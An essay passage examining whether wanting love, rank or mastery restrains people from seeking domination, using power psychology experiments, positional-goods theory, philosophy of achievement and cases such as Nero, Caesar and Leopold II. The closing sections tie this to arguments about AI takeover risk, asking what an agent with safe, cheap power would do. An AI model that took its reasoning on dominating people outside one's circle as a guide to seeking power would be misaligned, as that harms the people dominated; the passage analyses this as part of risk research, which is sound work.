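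In the first three studies, participants with more power were more likely to think that the person doing a favour wanted something in return. This made them less thankful, less inclined to return the favour and less trusting. The fourth study looked at married couples, using the difference between their incomes as a stand-in for power. Spouses who explained favours this way also tended to report worse relationships. The results based on roles are probably better evidence than those based on priming, since other psychologists have often failed to replicate priming effects. The marriage study can't easily show whether the cynicism or the unhappiness came first, because people in unhappy marriages may become cynical about favours.

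The suspicion may also be reasonable. A manager probably does receive more favours with strings attached than her assistant does. When participants only imagined a favour, the researchers had no real giver whose motives they could check, so the results do not show whether the powerful were too cynical or the powerless too trusting. But even suspicion that is usually right can reduce people's regard for the powerful person. If an assistant brings his manager soup when she is ill, purely out of kindness, and she thanks him coolly because she thinks he wants a promotion, he may not do it again.

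Other research suggests that power could make people more grateful. An article on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), drawing on work by Bartlett, Valdesolo and Arpin (2019), suggests that powerful people tend to have high self-esteem, so they may readily accept kindness as sincere, since that reflects well on them. This is plausible, and it would make such people more pleasant to do favours for, but it would not make them better at spotting flattery. A vain tyrant may never have had Hiero's doubts, even though his courtiers were just as frightened.

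### When control reduces what people give

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether control itself makes people less generous. In their game, one player, the agent, decides how much to do for another player, the principal. Before the agent decides, the principal can either set a minimum or leave the agent free. Purely selfish agents would do as little as allowed, so the principal could only gain by setting a minimum.

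Most agents did less when the principal chose to control them by setting a minimum. When asked how they felt, most of those who had reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. But the principal's earnings did not consistently rise or fall as the control became stricter.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose six of ten agents would freely give 30 points each and the other four would give nothing. A principal who sets no minimum receives 180. If he sets a minimum of 5, the six generous agents feel insulted and give only 15 each, the four selfish ones give 5 each, and he receives 110. If he sets a minimum of 20, all ten give exactly 20 and he receives 200, more than he got by trusting them.

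However, what the principal receives beyond the minimum falls from 180 to 60 and then to nothing. A principal who wants points should choose the strict minimum, but one who wants people to be generous to him should leave them free, even though four of them would then give him nothing.

In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated Falk and Kosfeld's experiment four times and added an extension. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but FORRT's online atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed on its page *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Control can have a hidden cost without backfiring, as in the invented example, where the strict minimum offends the generous agents but still benefits whoever sets it.

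How control comes about also seems to matter. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider (2012) studied players who had made informal agreements, and found that a minimum both players had accepted often did not reduce effort. In a later, similar experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound both players. This fits what the resentful agents told Falk and Kosfeld, because neither side has reason to take a rule that binds both as an accusation against it in particular. Domination has neither of these protections, because it is one-sided and its subjects have not agreed to it.

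The experiments support the general idea that people may withhold from someone who controls them what they would have offered to someone who left them free. But points in a laboratory game are very different from friendship, and giving less to a stranger who seems to distrust you is a milder reaction than ceasing to love someone.

### Power, loneliness and happiness

Even if power hides affection and discourages it, powerful people seem to be less lonely than others. *Not so lonely at the top* (Waytz and colleagues, 2015) reports eight studies that support this. People who generally felt powerful were less lonely than people who did not. To test whether power was the cause, the researchers had participants write about episodes from their own lives, assigned them to positions, or gave them control over resources. In each case, the participants with more power felt less lonely. Compared with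 a baseline group, high power reduced loneliness and low power increased it.

This evidence is stronger than Xenophon's invented conversation, but it concerns how lonely people feel, not how much others care for them. The researchers traced the effect to the need to belong. The powerful were apparently less lonely because they needed other people less. That would agree with earlier research they cite, in which power made people feel more self-sufficient, less willing to help and less keen on contact with subordinates. So a person who gained power might want friendship less, and would then hardly notice any damage the power had done to his friendships.

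Kifer and colleagues (2013) also found a benefit of power in *The Good Life of the Powerful*. They surveyed people about their lives in general, work, romantic relationships and friendships, and in all four surveys those who felt more powerful reported greater wellbeing. An experiment gave the same result. Their explanation is that power lets people act on what they really think and want, which makes them feel more authentic and therefore happier.

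Hiero would find the romantic and friendship surveys the most surprising, because he thought power did the most harm in those relationships. But a woman who says she feels powerful in a friendship probably means that her friend listens to her and that they often see the film she wants to see, and her friend can still stop answering her calls. People also have this kind of influence partly because they are liked, and the surveys alone cannot separate the effect of being liked on happiness from the effect of power.

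Galinsky co-wrote both this paper and the one on favours, and their findings are compatible. A manager may doubt her assistant's compliments and still be happier than he is, because she has more say over her own day.

### From the manager to the tyrant

Participants in these experiments had power over other people but did not dominate them. Most had a little authority over strangers for a short time, after which the strangers went home, and none could imprison anybody.

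The studies count against the claim that any power over people spoils relations with them. They are less informative about severe power, and how far they can be extrapolated depends on the mechanism. Sincere regard probably becomes harder to tell from feigned regard as threats grow, because a harsher penalty gives insincere people a stronger reason to pretend. No comparable reasoning shows that loneliness keeps falling as power increases. The results on control were mixed even at small scale, so it would be rash to extend them to a police state.

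The kind of power matters too. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Kifer and colleagues want later research to separate positive kinds of power, such as charisma, from negative kinds, such as punishment. This resembles the difference between prestige and dominance. A study that measures only how powerful people say they feel groups admired surgeons with feared foremen. If most of its participants are more like the surgeons, we can learn little from its results about power based on fear.

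A tyrant differs from a manager in how many of the people around him he has power over, as well as in how severely he can punish them. A manager has power over perhaps a dozen people, and in the evening she sees a husband, a sister and old friends who have nothing to fear from her. If her staff only pretend to like her, she still has people who do, and she can compare how the two groups treat her. A tyrant has power over nearly everyone he meets. Hiero says that before he took power he drank and sang with companions who enjoyed his company as much as he enjoyed theirs, but that now he has slaves instead of friends and sees no goodwill in their faces.

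## Rank: when force raises standing and when it does not

Many people want to stand above others, and some want it for its own sake. Rank depends on other people, as friendship does, but power can often secure it because a person can rise by pushing others down. Hiero could be quite sure that nobody in Syracuse outranked him, even though he could not be sure of a single friend there.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

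The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it succinctly. According to the reconstruction in *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025), he meant scarce goods whose supply can be increased little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Old Masters are an example, because nobody can make more of them. Other positional goods are scarce for social reasons. A beach is no longer undiscovered once enough tourists find it, and Hirsch thought people enjoy leading a group less when they have to share the job.

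Hirsch probably called these goods positional because a person's access to them depends on how much they have of something else, usually money, compared with other people. If two houses come up for sale in an attractive neighbourhood, they go to the two buyers who can and will pay the most. If everybody's income doubles, the same two buyers will probably get them at a higher price. Senior jobs depend on qualifications, so people spend more years in education to reach posts that once required fewer. Hirsch called the competition a zero-sum game, meaning that one person's gain is always another's loss. Tyssedal points out that this is only roughly right, since a suburb can usually take a few more houses and still feel like a suburb.

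Wanting a positional good is different from having a positional goal. A woman may want a house by the sea because she loves swimming, and not care how her house compares with other people's. She still has to outbid somebody for it. Taking it by force would also work, because the swimming would be just as good. So power can help people get positional goods even if they have no interest in rank.

The economist Robert Frank also uses the term "positional goods", for goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others of their kind. A nice suit, one of his examples, may stop looking nice in a room full of better ones. Frank's definition is closer to a positional goal, though comparison can matter without rank. Tyssedal's example is a pair of headphones that sounds worse once its owner has tried a better pair. Hirsch's and Frank's definitions both apply to the top of any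 ranking, where the number of places is, in Frank's words, "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic".

### More, or more than others

In 1998 the economist Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey on how much people care about relative position. They asked people to choose between a world where they have more of something than everybody else and a world where everybody has more of it but they have less than the rest. For example, a question might offer four weeks' holiday when others get two, or six weeks when others get eight. Anyone who picks the four weeks gives up two weeks of holiday to have more than others.

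The answers depended heavily on what people were comparing. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Solnick and Hemenway's finding that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and holiday time the least. In a survey they published in 2005, health and safety were among the least positional. People also cared more about relative position for good things, such as meals out, than for bad ones, such as unpleasant dental work. Grolleau and Saïd (2008) repeated the approach in France in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* and got results "mostly consistent" with the American ones. It is less clear who cares most about position. The 2005 survey found no significant effect of gender, while other research quoted in the same post found that women care more than men about relative income.

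All these choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to give anything up. A person can also choose the world in which she is ahead without having a positional goal. Good looks help people find partners and intelligence helps them get jobs, but how much they help depends partly on the competition. The woman who wants a house by the sea has good reason to prefer a smaller income that is higher than her neighbours' to a larger one that isn't. A holiday, on the other hand, is about as restful however long the neighbours are away. The surveys are therefore good evidence that people care about relative position, but much weaker evidence about how many want it for its own sake.

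### Five people in a ranking

Suppose Ada, Bruno, Chen, Dora and Emil are ranked first to fifth as violinists. If Chen rises from third to first, Ada and Bruno each drop a place. The five ranks add up to fifteen in any order, even with ties, as long as each person who ties is given the average of the tied places.

Two people who both want to be first cannot both succeed, however rich or well-meaning they are. Positional goals are therefore rivalrous by definition, unlike the goal of friendship, which two lonely people can both achieve by becoming friends. The fact that positional goals are social does not make them harmless.

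What Chen could gain by violence depends on exactly what he wants.

| What Chen does | His rank | People he is ahead of | Share of the others he is ahead of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3rd of 5 | 2 | 50% |
| Kills Ada | 2nd of 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Kills Ada and Bruno | 1st of 3 | 2 | 100% |
| Kills all four | 1st of 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Breaks Ada's and Bruno's violins | 1st of 5 | 4 | 100% |

If there are $n$ people and Chen has rank $r$, he is ahead of $n-r$ of them. Killing someone above him lowers both $n$ and $r$ by one, so his rank improves but he is ahead of no more people than before. Killing someone below him lowers only $n$, so his rank stays the same and he is ahead of one fewer person. If he kills everyone else, he ranks first but is ahead of nobody.

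A man who wants to stand higher than others therefore has a reason to keep some of them alive, but no reason to keep them free. Chen's best move in the table is to leave all four alive and stop the two better players from playing. Unlike Hegel's lord, who needed an independent person to acknowledge him, Chen only needs someone alive who is worse than he is.

People have one peaceful way around the arithmetic: they can care about different things. Ada can be first at the violin, Bruno at chess and Chen at cooking. The ranks in each activity still add up to fifteen, but all five people might come first at whatever matters most to them. This fails if Chen wants to be ahead at whatever the others value.

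### Deference as the price of lessons

Some people gain rank without threatening anyone. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes dominance from prestige, or "freely conferred deference", and explains prestige by the way humans learn. People pick up much of what they know by copying others, and someone who copies the best hunter will usually do better than someone who copies a hunter at random. But copying him well requires spending time near him. Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection therefore favoured learners who ingratiated themselves with the people they wanted to copy, in effect offering deference in exchange for the chance to learn.

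People give this kind of deference freely, but they want something in return. *The evolution of prestige* describes the learners' behaviour as sycophantic, so a great hunter may have as much trouble with flatterers as Hiero did. But while a courtier who stops flattering a tyrant may be killed, a learner who stops flattering the hunter loses his lessons and can look for another teacher, so the hunter keeps his rank only while he has something to offer.

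### Feared and respected in the same room

In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) tested whether both routes to high rank work within the same group. They introduce the idea with two businessmen who both reached the top. Henry Ford II humiliated his employees and reminded anyone who contradicted him that his name was on the building. Warren Buffett prefers to steer his executives gently, and business leaders travel to Nebraska to ask for his advice.

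In the first of two studies, nearly 200 people met in small groups of strangers. Each person privately ranked fifteen items in a survival exercise called Lost on the Moon, and then the group had to agree on a ranking. Afterwards the members rated one another on dominance, with statements such as "I am afraid of him/her", and on prestige, with statements such as "I respect and admire him/her". The psychologists also compared each person's private ranking with the group's, because a close match suggests that the person had swayed the others.

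The table shows how strongly dominance and prestige correlated with each outcome. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, as group members saw it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as outside observers saw it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Match between private and group rankings | 0.17 | 0.17 |
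| How much group members liked the person | −0.06 | 0.73 |

The figures in the top row may be high partly because the same people rated dominance, prestige and influence. The outside observers, who watched the groups on video, saw the same pattern, which makes this less of a concern. The effect on what the groups decided was much smaller. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

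Dominant people were influential, but their dominance barely affected how much other group members liked them. The average dominance score was only 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so group members probably felt very little real fear.

In the second study, new participants watched clips of these meetings while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They looked more at dominant people and at prestigious people than at people who were neither. So people can get attention and influence through either dominance or prestige, at least for an hour or so among strangers, but someone who also wants the others to like him has a good reason to choose prestige.

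Prestige does not always go to the people who know most. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports that neither prestige nor dominance was related to knowledge of the task. A woman who wants people to admire her for her knowledge may find that they freely admire a charming colleague who knows less.

### Which route lasts

Intimidation might work on strangers but become less effective as people get to know each other. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy* by following 263 students through a sixteen-week semester. The students worked in 66 randomly assigned groups, none with an official leader, on projects worth 30% of their grade. They rated one another in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16.

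In week 2, dominant students and prestigious students tended to have high rank. After that, gains in prestige predicted later gains in rank, with an estimated effect of 0.33 (plausible range 0.05 to 0.66). The estimate for dominance was 0.12 (−0.09 to 0.38), a range that includes both zero and an effect as large as the estimate for prestige. Redhead and colleagues call the dominance result inconclusive, so it does not show that dominance stops working.

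They also found that rank raised prestige, and that this effect was larger than the effect of prestige on rank. Students apparently came to respect whoever was already in charge. This might let a bully win respect indirectly, by forcing his way to the top and then being respected for his position. But dominance had no substantial effect on later prestige in these groups, so few students can have won much respect this way.

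It is also hard to rule by fear in a student project, because students can do little to a classmate who ignores them. Redhead and colleagues expected dominance to fade there, but they expect it to last longer where violence is normal or where an official position lets someone reward and punish people. A tyrant usually has both advantages. Joey Cheng, one of the psychologists who ran the student study, later co-wrote research that found that dominance, too, can help people keep their rank over time.

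People are generally reluctant to choose a dominant leader, but less so in times of economic uncertainty or competition between groups, according to *Rebels with a cause?*, a paper on how breaking norms affects influence. Villagers at war, for example, may prefer a man who frightens them because they expect him to frighten the enemy more. His rank then depends on the villagers' consent as well as the enemy's fear.

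### Whose ranking counts

If force can raise a person's rank, the desire for rank does not by itself explain why so few capable people try to dominate others. One reason may be that most people care about their rank within a fairly small *reference group*, the people they compare themselves with.

The University of Vermont, where Solnick taught, summed up her later research by saying that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses" when they compare themselves economically with their neighbours, so a small lead over people nearby is enough. Everyday life also offers many small rankings. Redhead and colleagues note that the same person may be the head of a household, a subordinate among friends and somewhere in the middle at work. Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2012), among others, have linked higher standing with greater wellbeing. If respect from a dozen colleagues provides much of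 that benefit, a person can have it without ruling anybody.

A baker who wants to be the most admired of the five in her town can rise no further once she is first. Gaining power over strangers by conquering the next province would not improve her rank, and might lower it by bringing better bakers into the comparison.

This protects the strangers but not the other four bakers, since she might still spread rumours about their flour. Reference groups also change. The champion of a chess club may start comparing himself with the champions of other clubs, and then with the best players in the country, so a person who keeps winning may never run out of people to overtake.

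The harm people do to gain rank depends on how they measure rank as well as on the size of their reference group. A king may compare himself with only a dozen other kings, but he may need a war to get ahead of them. Xenophon's Simonides tells Hiero that his real competitors are the rulers of other cities, and that he should beat them by making his own city the happiest. A ruler who measured rank by the number of cities he conquered would have the same few competitors but would do far more harm.

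A small reference group also restrains only people who care about their place in it. Someone who wants as many people as possible beneath him gains from every province he conquers. If Chen were ahead of his four rivals and then annexed a town of ten thousand weaker violinists, he would still rank first, but he would be ahead of 10,004 people instead of four.

### Fear, height and admiration

For someone who wants to be feared, force is about as direct a method as any. It also works for someone who wants to rank above others in anything he can gain by taking, such as wealth, land or the number of people who take his orders. A conqueror who has robbed his neighbours is richer than they are, whether or not they think he deserves to be.

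Force does not help someone who wants to be admired for their merits. A general can make poets praise him and seize the presidency of their society, but he cannot make them think well of his poems by threatening them. Hegel's lord failed to get the recognition he wanted for the same reason.

Force can satisfy many ambitions for rank only in part. Someone who wants to lead a profession usually wants his colleagues to follow his decisions and to think him the right person to make them, and force can secure only the first. Someone who wants lasting fame can use force to put his face on every coin and burn his critics' books, but he cannot threaten historians born after his death. A ruler who wants to be the best at something can rig the contest, but that will not make him any better at it.

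The evidence suggests that people who want both power and admiration can use force and still be admired. In the Lost on the Moon groups, dominance and prestige were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so pushy people were generally no less respected than others. Cheng and colleagues also point out that a teacher can rule some pupils by controlling rewards and punishments while others respect her for her wisdom.

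A ruler can divide people in the same way on a much larger scale. If he wants admiration from other kings and obedience from his peasants, his wish for admiration gives him a reason not to threaten the kings but no reason to spare the peasants.

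## Mastery: why power cannot replace one's own skill

A person can freely give someone else love or respect, but not skill. If an uncle chooses to lose to his niece at chess out of kindness, her win doesn't show any skill.

Compulsion doesn't have to spoil a display of skill the way it spoils friendship. Suppose a king orders a grandmaster to play his best. If the grandmaster obeys and the king wins, the king really has beaten him, even though the grandmaster had no choice about playing. But the king can't be sure the grandmaster obeyed.

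### The child who plays for sweets

In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who loves candy but has no wish to learn the game. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child tries hard, but as long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if it will work. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually care about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, because a child who cares about those loses out by cheating.

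Candy is an *external good* of chess, because chess only happens to lead to it and there are always other ways to get it. For adults, the external goods include money and status. The *internal goods*, such as strategic imagination, are available only to someone who plays chess or a very similar game. A bigger child could take the candy by force without playing, but could not get strategic imagination that way.

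MacIntyre also thinks that when one person gains more external goods, there is typically less for others, while excellence benefits everyone who shares the activity. When W. G. Grace found a new way of batting, other cricketers could learn from it. So someone who wants the internal goods has less reason to hold rivals back than someone who wants to rank first.

Other people still matter, mainly as judges. MacIntyre argues that beginners have to accept that others know better and listen carefully to what they are told about their failings. A runner can rely on a stopwatch, whose reading cannot be changed by intimidation. A singer depends more on people who will tell her when she is flat. She may enjoy their esteem and gain prestige from it, but she needs their honesty to improve.

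MacIntyre grants that a great violinist can be vicious, but he thinks vicious people deny themselves the internal goods. This seems too strong. A chess player who bullies his wife but never cheats at chess apparently gets whatever chess has to offer. Caring about chess gives him a reason to play honestly, but it may not affect how he treats anyone away from the board.

### Obstacles that people choose

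The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In a passage of his book *The Grasshopper* (1978) quoted by The Marginalian (2026), he distinguishes two goals in a game. The *prelusory goal*, such as getting a ball into a hole, is one we can describe without mentioning the game. The *lusory goal* is winning, which we can describe only in terms of the game.

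A golfer could achieve the prelusory goal efficiently by carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. But she would not be playing golf, because the rules require her to use a club. Suits points out that games require players to choose inefficient means, which is irrational in most of life.

Power is often useful because it removes obstacles, but a golfer wants some obstacles to stay. If a king has every hole on his course widened, he will need fewer strokes but be no better at golf. He might still want other obstacles gone, such as traffic on the way to the course. So golfers have the usual reasons to acquire money and power, but those reasons don't extend to playing the game itself.

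Suits's definition does not cover every skill. A surgeon's obstacles are necessary, and if a pill worked as well as an operation, a good surgeon would prescribe the pill. But when she does operate, she still needs skill of her own.

### Difficulty and competence

The philosopher Gwen Bradford's account of achievement covers surgery as well as golf. She summarises her book *Achievement* (2015) in a post for the series *Featured Philosop-her* (2016). She argues that an achievement is a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in a product. The product may be worthless in itself, like being on top of a mountain. But reaching the top of Everest by helicopter is hardly an achievement, because it is too easy. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm.

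The competence condition excludes successes that aren't to a person's credit. Luck can still play a part, as it did in the development of penicillin. A king who frightens his opponents into losing has removed the difficulty of winning. If he has porters carry him up Everest, the climb may be very difficult, but the porters are the ones who show competence.

Bradford thinks difficult activities are good partly because they exercise the will, which she regards as a deeply characteristic human capacity. As evidence, she points out that people who usually avoid difficulty still take up hobbies like baking bread and brewing beer, even when they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere. Her view seems to imply that washing all one's clothes with a washboard is a valuable achievement too. She accepts that it is an achievement, but thinks people have better reasons to do other things.

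Difficulty is an imperfect guide to mastery, because experts find many things easy. Bradford herself counts learning to drive as an achievement, but not an ordinary drive afterwards. A concert pianist who plays a nursery tune beautifully shows great skill without much difficulty.

*The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) instead explains the value of achievement in terms of competition. If that is right, achievement is more like rank than Bradford suggests, and a person might gain something from other people's failures.

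Bradford's definition also fits some alarming projects, such as seizing a country, which is difficult and which a general may do very competently. If he wants to master conquest, being given a country would not satisfy him, so his desire for mastery gives him a reason to attack one.

### Nero at the Greek games

The emperor Nero, who ruled Rome from AD 54 to 68, wanted to excel at singing, acting and chariot racing. According to Suetonius, in *The Life of Nero*, he sent for Terpnus, the leading lyre player, as soon as he became emperor, and listened to him night after night. He then trained hard himself, lying on his back with a lead plate on his chest and giving up fruit to protect his voice, which Suetonius calls weak and husky. He also recruited more than five thousand young men to applaud him.

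Greek cities began sending Nero all their prizes for lyre playing, so he could have collected them without leaving Italy. He went to Greece to compete anyway. Suetonius writes that Nero thought only the Greeks had an ear for music, which suggests that he wanted both the prizes and an audience of good judges.

The organisers postponed the Olympics of AD 65 for two years so that Nero could enter all four major Greek festivals in one year, according to the sports database Olympedia. He received seven Olympic crowns, some in events that the organisers created for him and never held again.

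Nero drove a ten-horse chariot in one Olympic race. Suetonius reports that he fell out, got back in with help, and gave up before the finish, but still received the crown. He later gave the judges Roman citizenship and a large sum of money. Cassius Dio's *Roman History* also reports the fall and the crown, and adds that the later emperor Galba demanded the money back. Connected Contests, a database of ancient competitors, lists the race as a victory for Nero, with a comment that he could not have won.

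Nero received the crown, the title and a place in the records because he was emperor, but his rank could not make it true that he had finished first. He did win in the official sense that the judges named him the winner. But judges are supposed to report what happened on the track, and their report can be false.

His singing victories are harder to assess because a singing contest, unlike a race, is decided by judges' opinions. After years of training, he may sometimes have been the best singer present. But the judges had strong reasons to choose him however he sang, so he could learn very little from their verdicts, just as Hiero complained that he could learn little from people's shows of affection.

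Nero could not solve this problem by obeying the rules, because the judges knew who he was. Suetonius describes him as terrified of the judges and so scrupulous that he never dared to clear his throat. When he once dropped his sceptre during a tragedy, he feared they would disqualify him. But he also bribed strong competitors, and treated people as friends or enemies according to how warmly they had applauded.

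Dio writes that Nero sometimes lost chariot races on purpose to make his other wins more credible. This might have fooled spectators, but Nero still could not tell whether his rivals were really trying when he won. Dio also claims that Nero had the dancer Paris killed because he had hoped to learn dancing from Paris and was disappointed. If so, Nero's power let him get a teacher and then take revenge on him, but it did not give him the ability to dance.

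Both writers are hostile to Nero. Suetonius lists the performances among his "shameful and criminal deeds", and Dio is appalled that an emperor would train his voice. They probably thought it was about as disgraceful for an emperor to sing well in public as to sing badly, so they had little reason to record a fair victory. Their accounts of his hard training may also be meant as criticism.

Dio, a senator, wrote in the early third century, more than a hundred years after Nero's death. The later books of his history, including this one, survive mainly in summaries and extracts. He also writes that during the same tour, blood spurted from the ground when workmen began digging a canal. Both he and Suetonius mention the fall from the chariot, but Dio may have relied on Suetonius or on the same earlier source. Even if they invented the whole story, being given the crown would still be different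 from winning the race. If Nero did win some races fairly, he won them by driving well, which his rank could not do for him.

### What power can supply

Nero's power probably did help him sing better. It gave him the best teacher, time to practise, and an elocutionist who stayed at his side to warn him when he was straining his voice, none of which a shepherd with the same talent would have had.

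Some skills need far more support than singing does. A mathematician can do a great deal with paper, but an experimental physicist may need a large laboratory and hundreds of colleagues. MacIntyre calls physics a practice and the laboratory an institution. He holds that no practice survives for long without institutions, which have to acquire money and distribute power and status. He also worries that institutions corrupt the practices they support, because they compete for external goods.

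A physicist who cares only about doing good physics still has a reason to want control of the budget, because she can't use the accelerator while someone else is using it. Taking control by force could work too. If she seized the laboratory at gunpoint and ran an experiment well, the experiment and her skill would still be real, whereas a friendship obtained that way would not be. Her love of physics gives her a reason not to fake the results, but no reason not to take the laboratory from its director.

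Seizing the laboratory might still make her a worse physicist, because frightened colleagues may not point out mistakes in her calculations. This harm is causal, and she could reduce it by sending her work to strangers who don't know who wrote it. She can also repeat the experiment, since her instruments will give the same readings whoever is in charge.

Someone may also want another person to excel. The chess teacher László Polgár, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review: Raise a Genius!* (2017), says that coercion never gets serious results in teaching, especially at a high level. If he is right, a tyrant could not frighten his son into becoming a grandmaster. But this is one teacher's opinion, and some accomplished musicians had parents who made them practise.

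### Wanting to do it and wanting it done

Suppose a mathematician has spent eight years trying to prove a theorem, and then learns that a stranger has published a correct proof. She has what she wanted if her goal was only for someone to prove the theorem. But if she wanted to prove it herself, the stranger's proof doesn't achieve her goal, and reading it might spoil her chance of finding one unaided.

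In the first case, she has a world-state goal. In the second, her goal depends on how the proof comes about. Formal models can represent this kind of goal by assigning value to whole histories instead of only to their final states.

Power is much more useful for the world-state goal of having a theorem proved than for the goal of proving it oneself. A ruler who wanted the theorem proved could force a hundred mathematicians to work on it. A correct proof would be valid even if they wrote it out of fear, and others could check it line by line. If he wanted to prove it himself, he could force them to teach him, but he would still have to work out the proof.

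Wanting to be the first to prove it adds a positional goal, which would give the mathematician a reason to delay her rivals, perhaps by hiding a useful result from them. If she only wanted to find a proof herself, she could leave the stranger's paper unread and keep working on her own.

Many people want to do something themselves as well as to see it done. In *Failure*, Bradford observes that people often think at first that achievements are valuable because they accomplish some great good, such as curing cancer. Someone who valued cancer research only for its results would be just as happy if a rival found the cure. But a researcher might be delighted for the patients and still wish she had found it herself. If she would withhold data from a rival who was close to a cure, she cares more about finding it, or about the credit, than about the patients.

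Ambitions to help many people are often mainly of the second kind. A woman who wants to end a famine wants people to have food, and she probably doesn't care whether she grew it herself, so she might gladly accept command of every truck and warehouse in the country.

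## Why people with these goals still seek power, or do not

Power can be useful even to someone who mainly wants love, respect or skill. A father in a town full of armed gangs can keep his daughters safer if he leads one of the gangs, and they may love him more for it. Power can also free up time for friendship and practice, though a king who governs conscientiously may have little time for either. Power also attracts willing admirers. Some guests first go to a rich man's house for the food but keep going because they like him, and he would never have met them if he had been poor.

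Most of these benefits come from money or office, which people can have without dominating anybody. The gang leader's power, by contrast, rests on force, but he uses it against rival gangs and the shopkeepers who pay him, not against his daughters.

### Free friends and conquered strangers

A relational goal concerns particular people, or people of a certain kind. Suppose a man lives in a country of ten million and wants the regard of the 150 people he knows. This gives him a reason to leave those 150 people free, but he could dominate the other 99.9985% of the population without coercing anyone whose regard he wants.

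Julius Caesar treated Gauls and Roman senators very differently. He conquered Gaul between 58 and 50 BC, and Plutarch writes in his *Life of Caesar* that he killed a million people there and captured another million. The figures are probably exaggerated, but Plutarch offers them as praise. After the siege of Uxellodunum in 51 BC, Caesar cut off the hands of everyone who had carried weapons. His officer Hirtius, who finished Caesar's account of the war, explains that Caesar wasn't worried about seeming cruel because he was so well known for being mild.

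In 49 BC, Caesar turned his army against his Roman opponents, captured several senators at Corfinium and let them go. When Cicero praised him for it, Caesar wrote back that he didn't mind if they fought him again, because he wanted nothing more than to be true to himself and for them to be true to themselves. That is close to wanting them to respond to him freely.

Caesar's pardons did not always win his opponents over. Cato, the most stubborn of them, killed himself rather than accept one. Brutus and Cassius accepted pardons and later led the conspiracy to kill Caesar. Shortly before his death, Caesar saw Cicero sitting in a waiting room and remarked that Cicero must hate him. Pardoned senators knew that Caesar could have had them killed, so they may have resented even his generosity.

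But these troubles came from dominating Rome. Conquering Gaul had made Caesar more popular in Rome, and the Senate voted long public thanksgivings for his victories. Plutarch reports that Cato once proposed handing Caesar over to the Germans for attacking them during a truce. The other senators did not adopt the proposal.

Leopold II of Belgium kept the two groups further apart. In Belgium he was a constitutional king, and newspapers could criticise him. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State, which he never visited, as his personal possession. His agents took hostages and his soldiers killed and mutilated villagers to make people collect rubber. Meanwhile he presented himself as a philanthropist, hosted an international conference against the slave trade in Brussels, and spent money from the Congo on grand buildings in Belgium.

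Many Europeans admired Leopold for years, though they could safely have refused to. He lost the Congo after missionaries, the campaigner E. D. Morel and the British consul Roger Casement publicised the abuses there. So a ruler's wish for admiration can protect strangers, but only if his admirers find out how he treats those strangers and object.

People could want love and respect above everything else and still dominate nearly everyone, so if they rarely try to, there must be other reasons. This is a serious problem for the argument from human restraint.

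### If power were safe and cheap

The explanations of restraint are hard to tell apart when power is dangerous and difficult to get. Their predictions differ more for cases where someone could get power safely and easily.

| Why people show restraint | What someone with secure and cheap power would do |
|---|---|
| They want free responses from people they know | Leave those people free, and perhaps dominate others |
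| They could not succeed | Stop holding back |
| They fear punishment | Stop holding back |
| Extra resources are worth less and less to them | Take more than before, perhaps without limit |
| Life is too short to spend it gaining power | Hold back less, since power no longer takes decades to gain |
| They object morally to harming others | Still hold back, unless the prize outweighs the objection |
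| They have an inborn concern for approval | Hold back if the people whose approval they want would object |

Slavery is a partial test of whether people with these goals take power when the risk is low, because the law made power over certain people fairly safe for anyone who could afford it. In the 1860 census, about a quarter of free families in the American slave states owned slaves. Very few of these people can have wanted to be tyrants, and they presumably loved their children and wanted their neighbours' respect about as much as anyone does. Slaves were expensive, so the census does not show how many of the other families would have refused to own any.

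### Weakness, fear and having enough

Cleverness alone brings people little power. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

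In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The American has much more power because of the society he lives in. A genius alive today relies on the same society and lives much as the average American does.

A brilliant woman who wanted to rule the world would usually have no idea how to begin, so her never trying is little evidence about what she wants. Not knowing how to begin may be the main reason people so rarely attempt world domination.

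Fear of punishment restrains people who could gain power on a smaller scale. Grace notes that even particularly evil people usually avoid doing anything too objectionable, because it isn't in their interests, and she thinks incentives would probably work on a narrower range of motives in more capable creatures. A Virginia planter could legally chain up a man he had bought, but he would have risked prison for chaining up a white neighbour. He probably also wanted the neighbour's good opinion, so the comparison doesn't show how much of his restraint came from fear.

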